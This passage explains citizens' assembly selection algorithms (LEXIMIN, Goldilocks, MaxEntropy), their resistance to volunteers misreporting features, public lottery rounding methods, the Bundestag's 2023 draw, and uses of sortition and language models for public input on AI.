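These experiments model manipulation rather than observe it, and they use a relaxed version of the selection problem in which the panel has to match its targets only on average. The researchers expect similar behaviour under real quotas, and possibly worse in extreme cases. The only evidence of actual lying is anecdotal. Practitioners told Baharav and Flanigan that some people do misreport, usually acting alone, and tend to claim membership of marginalised groups when this is hard to verify.

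### Goldilocks: limiting both ends

An obvious remedy is minimax, which makes the highest selection probability as low as possible. Flanigan and colleagues show that, under minimax, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the pool size, provided the pool contains enough people with suitable profiles. No algorithm in the class they study can guarantee a faster decline.

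Minimax minimizes only the highest selection probability, so it can leave some volunteers with no chance. In the example with 799 honest old urban volunteers, it cuts the liar's chance from 100% to 9.9%, the same as that of each young urban and old rural volunteer. The chances of the 799 old urban volunteers then add up to 9.9%. Minimax allows either splitting this total evenly or giving it all to one person and nothing to the other 798, because the maximum is 9.9% both ways. In all eight real pools, the minimax-type algorithm also left at least one person with zero probability.

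Baharav and Flanigan's alternative, Goldilocks, penalises probabilities that are too high or too low. It minimises

$$\frac{\max_i p_i}{k/n} + \gamma\,\frac{k/n}{\min_i p_i}$$

The first term is the ratio of the highest probability to the average, and the second is the ratio of the average to the lowest. $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term, and Baharav and Flanigan mostly use 1. In the example, Goldilocks gives the liar a 57% chance and each honest old urban volunteer 0.07%. The reward for lying is still large, but smaller than under leximin, and the people with the lowest chances keep more than half the probability leximin gives them.

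The theoretical guarantees improve when every profile in the pool is common and nobody starts out excluded. A coalition of *c* liars can then raise a member's chance by at most a constant times $\sqrt{c}/n$ under Goldilocks, whereas under leximin the gain can be of order $c/n$. If a fixed share of the pool lies, a larger pool reduces the gain under Goldilocks, but not necessarily under leximin.

In seven of the nine real pools, Goldilocks came within 10% of the best possible minimum and maximum selection probabilities. In four of those seven, the quotas force someone's probability to be 1, so every algorithm achieves the best possible maximum. In the most difficult pool, Goldilocks's lowest probability was 70% of the best possible and its highest was 1.38 times the best possible, compared with 3.5 times for LEXIMIN.

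Goldilocks's Gini coefficients were only slightly worse than LEXIMIN's. A simulated liar who claimed the most underrepresented features also gained much less under Goldilocks, at least where the quotas did not already guarantee someone a seat. For an organiser worried about false answers, the small loss of equality seems worth accepting.

### Few distinct panels

LEXIMIN's list of panels can be short because column generation stops once it has enough of them. Gerwin, Szuca and colleagues (2025) treat this as a drawback in *Designing the Process of Random Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*. They compared LEXIMIN with simulated annealing, a search method that explores widely at random at first and gradually narrows in on good solutions. For an assembly in Geneva, 10,000 runs of simulated annealing produced 10,000 different panels, while LEXIMIN's list had 342. For an assembly in Copeland, LEXIMIN's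 list had only 74.

Gerwin and colleagues' results offer little support for their view that a large number of panels gives volunteers more ways to be selected. In nine of the ten assemblies they studied, LEXIMIN and simulated annealing reached exactly the same share of the pool. LEXIMIN had the lower Gini coefficient in nine of the ten. Simulated annealing had the lower standard deviation of selection probabilities in nine, which is consistent with LEXIMIN giving a few people very high chances.

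Their method tries to match exact demographic targets as closely as possible, and they prioritize this over equal chances of selection. It can therefore return a panel that breaks a quota, which is why de Azevedo and Gölz decline to compare it with their own algorithms.

However, a short list can tie some volunteers' chances of selection closely together, and it may happen to leave out whole kinds of panel that the quotas allow.

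### Drawing from every valid panel

The MaxEntropy algorithm of de Azevedo and Gölz goes to the other extreme and gives every valid panel the same probability. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is and is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The idea is easy to explain to the public as drawing *k* people from the pool at random, checking the quotas, and starting again if the panel breaks any of them.

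Done literally, this would take far too long. MaxEntropy instead counts panels. It goes through the pool one person at a time and keeps track of how many seats each feature has filled so far. If $\varphi(i, z)$ is the number of ways to complete a panel from person *i* onwards, given the seat counts *z*, then

$$\varphi(i, z) = \varphi(i+1,\, z + w_i) + \varphi(i+1,\, z)$$

where $w_i$ lists person *i*'s features. The first term counts the panels that include person *i* and the second counts those that don't. To draw a panel, the algorithm includes each person with probability equal to the first term divided by the total, which makes all valid panels equally likely.

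A direct calculation for a modest assembly could involve about 10²⁹ combinations of seat counts. De Azevedo and Gölz reduced this number by grouping identical volunteers, discarding counts that cannot lead to a valid panel, and checking some quotas only after the draw. With a 20-minute limit, MaxEntropy produced a panel for 78 of 86 real selection problems. The other eight problems all had at least eight quota categories. For the Climate Assembly UK pool, the counting took about ten minutes on a cloud machine and used up to 50 GB of memory, and drawing one panel took another six minutes.

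Equal chances for panels do not mean equal chances for people. In the example with Alice, Bob, Ciara, Dan and Ella, each of the five panels gets probability 1/5. Alice, Bob and Ciara are each on three panels and have a chance of 3/5, Dan has 4/5 and Ella has 2/5. LEXIMIN's lowest probability was 1/2. The results for the 47 real pools show the same loss:

| Algorithm | Average Gini coefficient | Median of the lowest probabilities | Average of the highest probabilities |
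|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 50.5% | 0.1% | 87.6% |
| MaxEntropy | 47.8% | 0.8% | 90.9% |
| Goldilocks | 44.3% | 5.0% | 95.8% |
| LEXIMIN | 44.1% | 5.2% | 97.5% |

MaxEntropy is fairer than LEGACY, but in a typical pool someone still has a chance of being selected below 1%. An organiser who adopted LEXIMIN to avoid such low chances would lose most of the benefit by switching to MaxEntropy.

De Azevedo and Gölz also prove that MaxEntropy resists manipulation at the best possible rate as the pool grows, this time with real quotas. For a panel of $k$ people drawn from a pool of $n$, their bound on anyone's selection probability is $k/(\kappa^k n)$, where $\kappa$ is roughly the share of the pool with the rarest profile needed to build a valid panel. With 30 seats and $\kappa = 0.1$, this bound is far above 1 for any pool that could exist, so the theorem offers no practical assurance for a panel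 of that size.

### Variety without giving up fairness

The stronger argument for maximum entropy is the variety of people within each panel. On 39 pools, de Azevedo and Gölz counted the average number of different feature combinations in a panel. On their normalised scale, MaxEntropy scored 0.914, LEGACY 0.908 and LEXIMIN 0.823. Features were also more strongly correlated within LEXIMIN's panels. The move from LEGACY to LEXIMIN therefore made panels less diverse by this measure, which reflects the mix of profiles in a panel rather than how well the panel matches the population.

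They also tested how well panels represent features that have no quotas by removing one category, such as age, from the quotas, running each algorithm, and checking how often the panel met the removed quotas anyway. LEXIMIN generally did worse than MaxEntropy, and in many cases no panel on its list met them. Some of these failures are to be expected because the list is short. If one valid panel in a thousand meets the removed quotas, a list of 300 will usually contain none. But an assembly draws from only one list, and a volunteer or critic can fairly complain if that list rules out a balanced panel.

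The results for a second algorithm, FairMaxEntropy, suggest that LEXIMIN's fairness does not require this. FairMaxEntropy takes target selection probabilities, such as LEXIMIN's, and looks for the most spread-out panel distribution that produces them. It gives each person a weight $\mu_i$ and makes a panel's probability proportional to the product of its members' weights. It then samples panels, raises the weights of people who appear less often than their target, lowers the weights of those who appear more often, and repeats.

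For the five volunteers, the result would be LEXIMIN's published distribution, which treats Alice and Ciara exactly alike. On the 39 real pools, FairMaxEntropy with LEXIMIN's targets scored 0.910 for variety of profiles, almost as high as MaxEntropy, and did better than LEXIMIN on the missing quotas. The lack of variety that Gerwin and colleagues criticise therefore seems to come from column generation, and organisers can in principle avoid it without accepting lower minimum chances.

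FairMaxEntropy is still slow. With a 30-minute limit, it handled 48 of the 86 problems using LEXIMIN's targets, and only five of the ten pools from the 2021 comparison, not including Climate Assembly UK's. Some runs stopped well short of their targets. In one pool, the algorithm completed only two rounds of adjustment, which raised the lowest probabilities noticeably but not to LEXIMIN's levels.

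## Use in practice: public lotteries, software and assemblies on AI

LEXIMIN's last step is a random draw from its panel distribution. When a computer makes this draw in private, nobody can check it, and volunteers who are not selected cannot tell whether they had a 5% chance or none. In 2020 LEXIMIN's designers helped the American organisation "of by for*" make the draw in public.

### Three lottery balls in Michigan

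The organisation was recruiting a panel in Michigan on COVID-19 policy. Flanigan and colleagues converted LEXIMIN's panel distribution into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, with each number equally likely to be drawn. The same panel could appear on the list several times, which raised its probability of selection. At a live event, lottery machines then drew the three digits one at a time, narrowing the list to 100 panels, then ten, then one.

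A personal web page showed each volunteer how many of the 1,000 panels they were on. Someone on 47 panels had a 4.7% chance of being selected. Volunteers could look up other people's chances the same way, by counting panels.

### Rounding without losing fairness

A list of *m* equally likely panels can only give each panel a probability that is a multiple of 1/*m*, so it usually cannot match LEXIMIN's probabilities exactly. The published probabilities for Alice, Bob, Ciara, Dan and Ella were 1/3, 1/12, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/4, which a list of 12 panels matches exactly with 4, 1, 1, 3 and 3 copies.

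A list of ten panels cannot give Alice, Ciara and Dan equal chances. They fill two seats on every panel, so they share 20 places across the ten panels. The most even split is 7, 7 and 6, so one of them drops from a 66.7% chance to 60%. If that person is Ciara, her chance is lower than Alice's, although their features are identical. With 1,000 panels, the most even split is 667, 667 and 666, and the difference shrinks to 0.1 percentage points.

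Careless rounding could distort volunteers' chances much more in a real pool. Suppose a volunteer is on 200 of LEXIMIN's panels, and rounding lowers the probability of each by 0.0004. Together, these errors lower the volunteer's chance of selection by 8 percentage points, which is more than the average chance at Climate Assembly UK. The probabilities therefore have to be rounded in a coordinated way, so that the errors cancel out.

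*Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) proves that for any panel distribution, there is a list of *m* panels that changes nobody's selection probability by more than *k/m*, where *k* is the number of seats.

The proof adapts a rounding method by József Beck and Tibor Fiala. Multiplying each panel's probability by *m* gives the number of copies it should have on the list, which may be a fraction such as 3.4. The algorithm adjusts these numbers together until each has been rounded up or down to a whole number. As long as a volunteer is on more than *k* panels whose numbers are still fractional, the algorithm keeps that volunteer's total number of copies constant.

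This is always possible. If *F* panels are still fractional, they have *kF* seats between them, so fewer than *F* volunteers can be on more than *k* of them. The algorithm therefore has more numbers to adjust than volunteers' totals to keep fixed. The copies must also keep adding up to *m*, but the argument still works because no two panels in the original distribution are the same. Once a volunteer is on *k* or fewer fractional panels, the algorithm stops keeping their total fixed. Each of those panels can then change by less than one copy, so the volunteer's total changes by less than *k* copies out of *m*.

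Three balls are too few to make this guarantee useful for a large panel. With 1,000 panels and Climate Assembly UK's 110 seats, *k/m* is 11 percentage points, well above the average chance of 6.4%. A fourth ball would reduce it to 1.1 points and a fifth to 0.11.

A second theorem often gives a better bound. If the pool contains *C* different combinations of features, some list changes nobody's probability by more than a constant times

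$$\frac{\sqrt{C \log C}}{m}$$

This proof treats people with identical features as interchangeable. It rounds a distribution over types of panel, defined by how many people they contain with each combination of features, and then fills the seats with actual volunteers. The resulting list can include panels that LEXIMIN never generated. The theorem requires people with the same features to start with equal chances of selection, as they do under LEXIMIN when quotas are the only constraints.

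In some cases, every list of *m* panels changes someone's probability by at least a constant times $\sqrt{k}/m$, so no rounding method can do better. Flanigan and colleagues construct cases where the lowest selection probability falls by this much. Even an algorithm that protected the people with the lowest chances, and let everyone else's probabilities move more freely, could not avoid the loss there.

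They then tested three methods on 11 real pools, using lists of 1,000 panels. One used integer programming to find the list with the highest minimum selection probability, choosing only from panels that the original distribution used. The other two were Beck and Fiala's method and Pipage rounding, which is randomised. The table shows how far the minimum selection probability fell in five of the pools, in percentage points.

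| Pool | Lowest probability before rounding | Loss, integer programming | Loss, Pipage | Loss, Beck–Fiala | Largest loss the theorems allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sf(e), Climate Assembly UK | 2.6% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 5.38 |
| cca | 2.4% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 4.51 |
| obf | 4.7% | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3.00 |
| nexus | 32.5% | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 2.84 |
| mass | 20.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

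Flanigan and colleagues' conclusion that transparency brings practically no loss of fairness is reasonable for integer programming, which never reduced the lowest chance of selection by more than 0.21 percentage points. But Pipage rounding cut the lowest chance at Climate Assembly UK by almost a quarter, from 2.6% to about 2.0%. An organiser with a pool that large should use integer programming or draw a fourth ball. For Climate Assembly UK and "cca", the theorems alone would allow someone's chance to fall to zero, because the permitted loss is larger than the original probability. In the other nine pools, they guarantee everyone a positive chance.

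Pipage rounding has the advantage that its randomness keeps each volunteer's overall chance of selection exactly as it was under LEXIMIN until the list is fixed. The finished list then gives some people a slightly better chance than others.

Onlookers at a public lottery can check everyone's chances, but they cannot tell whether those chances are the fairest possible. A volunteer might be on 990 of the 1,000 panels because they have a rare feature that the quotas require, or because the organiser favoured a friend. To tell the difference, someone would have to check the optimisation that produced the list of panels.

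### The German parliament's lottery

Colorado held a similar lottery for an assembly on childcare in 2023, according to Procaccia's lecture slides. That July, Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, used one to choose the members of its first citizens' assembly, which was on nutrition.

The Bundestag's *So funktioniert die Auslosung* (2023) describes a plan to generate a large number of valid panels for the draw with the method from the Nature paper. A few days before the draw, each volunteer would receive the numbers of the panels they were on. The plan cites the Nature paper but does not name LEXIMIN. The paper's framework can optimise several measures of fairness, so the citation alone does not show which one the organisers chose.

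Of 19,327 people invited, 2,220 volunteered, according to *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023). An algorithm compiled 1,000 panels of 160 people, and Bärbel Bas, the president of the Bundestag, drew panel 187. The average volunteer was on 72 of the panels and so had a 7.2% chance of being selected.

Diet was one of the six quota categories. The organisers expected vegetarians and vegans to volunteer at a higher rate than others, so they planned to give them 19 of the 160 seats, in line with their 12% share of the population. Volunteers described their own diets. If the organisers were right about who would volunteer, a vegetarian could have improved their chances of selection by claiming to eat meat. Baharav and Flanigan designed Goldilocks to limit this kind of manipulation.

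The Bundestag had also guarded against manipulation at an earlier stage, when it chose the municipalities whose residents would receive invitations. A computer selected them using random numbers from the NIST Randomness Beacon, an American public service that publishes new numbers every minute. At about 2 p.m. on 25 April 2023, officials announced that they would use the numbers published at 4 p.m. Nobody knew those numbers yet, so the officials could not steer the result or quietly repeat the draw until they liked it.

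### Panelot and the Sortition Foundation's software

Flanigan and colleagues made LEXIMIN available in an open-source selection tool and on Panelot, a website where organisers can run it without installing anything. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels. Other early users were Cascadia and "of by for*" in the United States, the Danish Board of Technology, Nexus in Germany and Particitiz in Belgium.

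Later accounts are less precise. Procaccia (2022) wrote that many practitioners around the world were using the algorithm. In 2026 de Azevedo and Gölz described the family of algorithms that includes LEXIMIN, maximin and Goldilocks as widely used. An undated page by the participation network People Powered, *Panelot random selection algorithm*, still gives the number of assemblies as over 40. The Sortition Foundation's *Sortition Services* (2025) mentions hundreds of events since 2017, but that figure covers all the foundation's work, including events held before LEXIMIN existed.

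The same brochure advertises to clients a lottery "proven to give the fairest chance of selection" and cites the Nature paper. The proof depends on how fairness is measured, and no theorem establishes which measure an organiser should prefer.

The Sortition Foundation's current software library offers a choice of algorithms. The default is maximin, according to the foundation's *Core Concepts*. Leximin requires Gurobi, a solver that needs a commercial or academic licence, and the documentation suggests that leximin may be more than routine selections need. The foundation may use a different algorithm from the public default for its own clients.

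Choosing maximin over leximin can noticeably change an individual volunteer's chance of selection. In the five-person example, maximin allows a coin flip between {Alice, Bob, Ciara} and {Alice, Dan, Ella}, which guarantees Alice a seat but gives Ciara, who has the same features, only a 1/2 chance. Maximin still avoids the near-zero chances of selection that occur under LEGACY.

The library also includes DiversiMax, which looks for the single panel with the greatest variety of profiles, so there is no lottery among panels at this stage.

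Users can set the library's random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so that an auditor can repeat a selection exactly. The documentation advises against fixed seeds for real selections. An organiser who chooses the seed could try several and keep the one that produces the panel they prefer. The Bundestag avoided this problem by committing to use the beacon's random numbers before they were generated.

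### Is it worth giving up some fairness for a simpler algorithm?

*Why Sortition Algorithms?*, an online introduction by the Sortition Foundation, suggests that it may be worth giving up a little mathematical fairness for an algorithm that the public can understand more easily. MaxEntropy is a natural candidate, and in April 2026 de Azevedo and Gölz announced that Panelot would offer it in an upcoming release. The planned interface shows how each added quota category reduces the number of possible panels. This could help organisers see which quotas are hardest to meet.

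But using MaxEntropy would make selection noticeably less fair, because the volunteers with the lowest chances of being selected would lose most of what they gain under LEXIMIN.

MaxEntropy is also harder to turn into an accurate public lottery. The rounding methods above need a short list of panels and their probabilities, but MaxEntropy spreads its probability over every valid panel. De Azevedo and Gölz can only draw panels independently and list those. For a pool of 1,000 people and a list of 10,000 panels, they show that, with at least 99% probability, everyone's chance of selection will be within 2.5 percentage points of its value under MaxEntropy. With 1,000 panels, the same formula gives a margin of 7.8 points.

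A numbered lottery already makes the draw easy to follow, whichever algorithm produced the list of panels. MaxEntropy adds a simple explanation of where those panels came from. If critics mainly doubt the draw, an organiser therefore has little reason to give up LEXIMIN's higher minimum chances of selection.

### Members who drop out

A panel meets its quotas when it is drawn, but members can drop out before the assembly meets, which may be months later. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, racial minorities, Indigenous people and people with the least education dropped out disproportionately often. Organisers usually have to choose substitutes before they know who will leave. The paper's method uses past assemblies to estimate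 each member's chance of dropping out, simulates many possible sets of dropouts, and picks the substitutes who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real data, it represented the population better than current practice while using fewer substitutes. The researchers also extend the method to other precautions against dropouts, and to cases where the substitutes themselves drop out.

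### Public input into AI

Organisers have also used random selection to consult the public about AI. In 2023 the British group Connected by Data convened the People's Panel on AI, whose eleven members followed public events held around the UK government's AI Safety Summit and wrote recommendations. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, a panel of 60 randomly selected people discussed the EU's approach to AI.

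The British panel had only eleven seats, which limits what any selection algorithm could do for it. A group that makes up 5% of the population would get three seats on a panel of 60, but its share of eleven seats is about half a seat, so quotas can only be coarse.

Two of LEXIMIN's designers, Gölz and Procaccia, have also worked on combining the views that people express. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), they and their colleagues use a language model to draft statements of opinion and predict how strongly each participant would agree with them. An algorithm then selects a short list of statements and assigns each person to one, with roughly the same number of participants per statement.

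The guarantee covers groups large enough to deserve their own statement, which means 20 people if there are 100 participants and five statements. There should be no other statement that everyone in such a group would rate above a certain level while they all rate their assigned statements below it. The proof assumes that the language model answers its queries correctly, so the researchers test separately how well it does this.

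One application was a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and OpenAI supported the project through a grant programme on democratic input into AI. This directly links the researchers behind LEXIMIN to an AI developer's call for public input, but the project's method does a different job from LEXIMIN, which selects an assembly's members and has no role in turning their views into a recommendation.

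A fair draw also does not oblige anyone to act on the assembly's recommendations. After the German lottery, Bas said that members of parliament would decide which recommendations to implement and be responsible for that choice. An AI company that consults a panel can likewise ignore its advice, unless the company has committed beforehand to act on it or the law requires it to.
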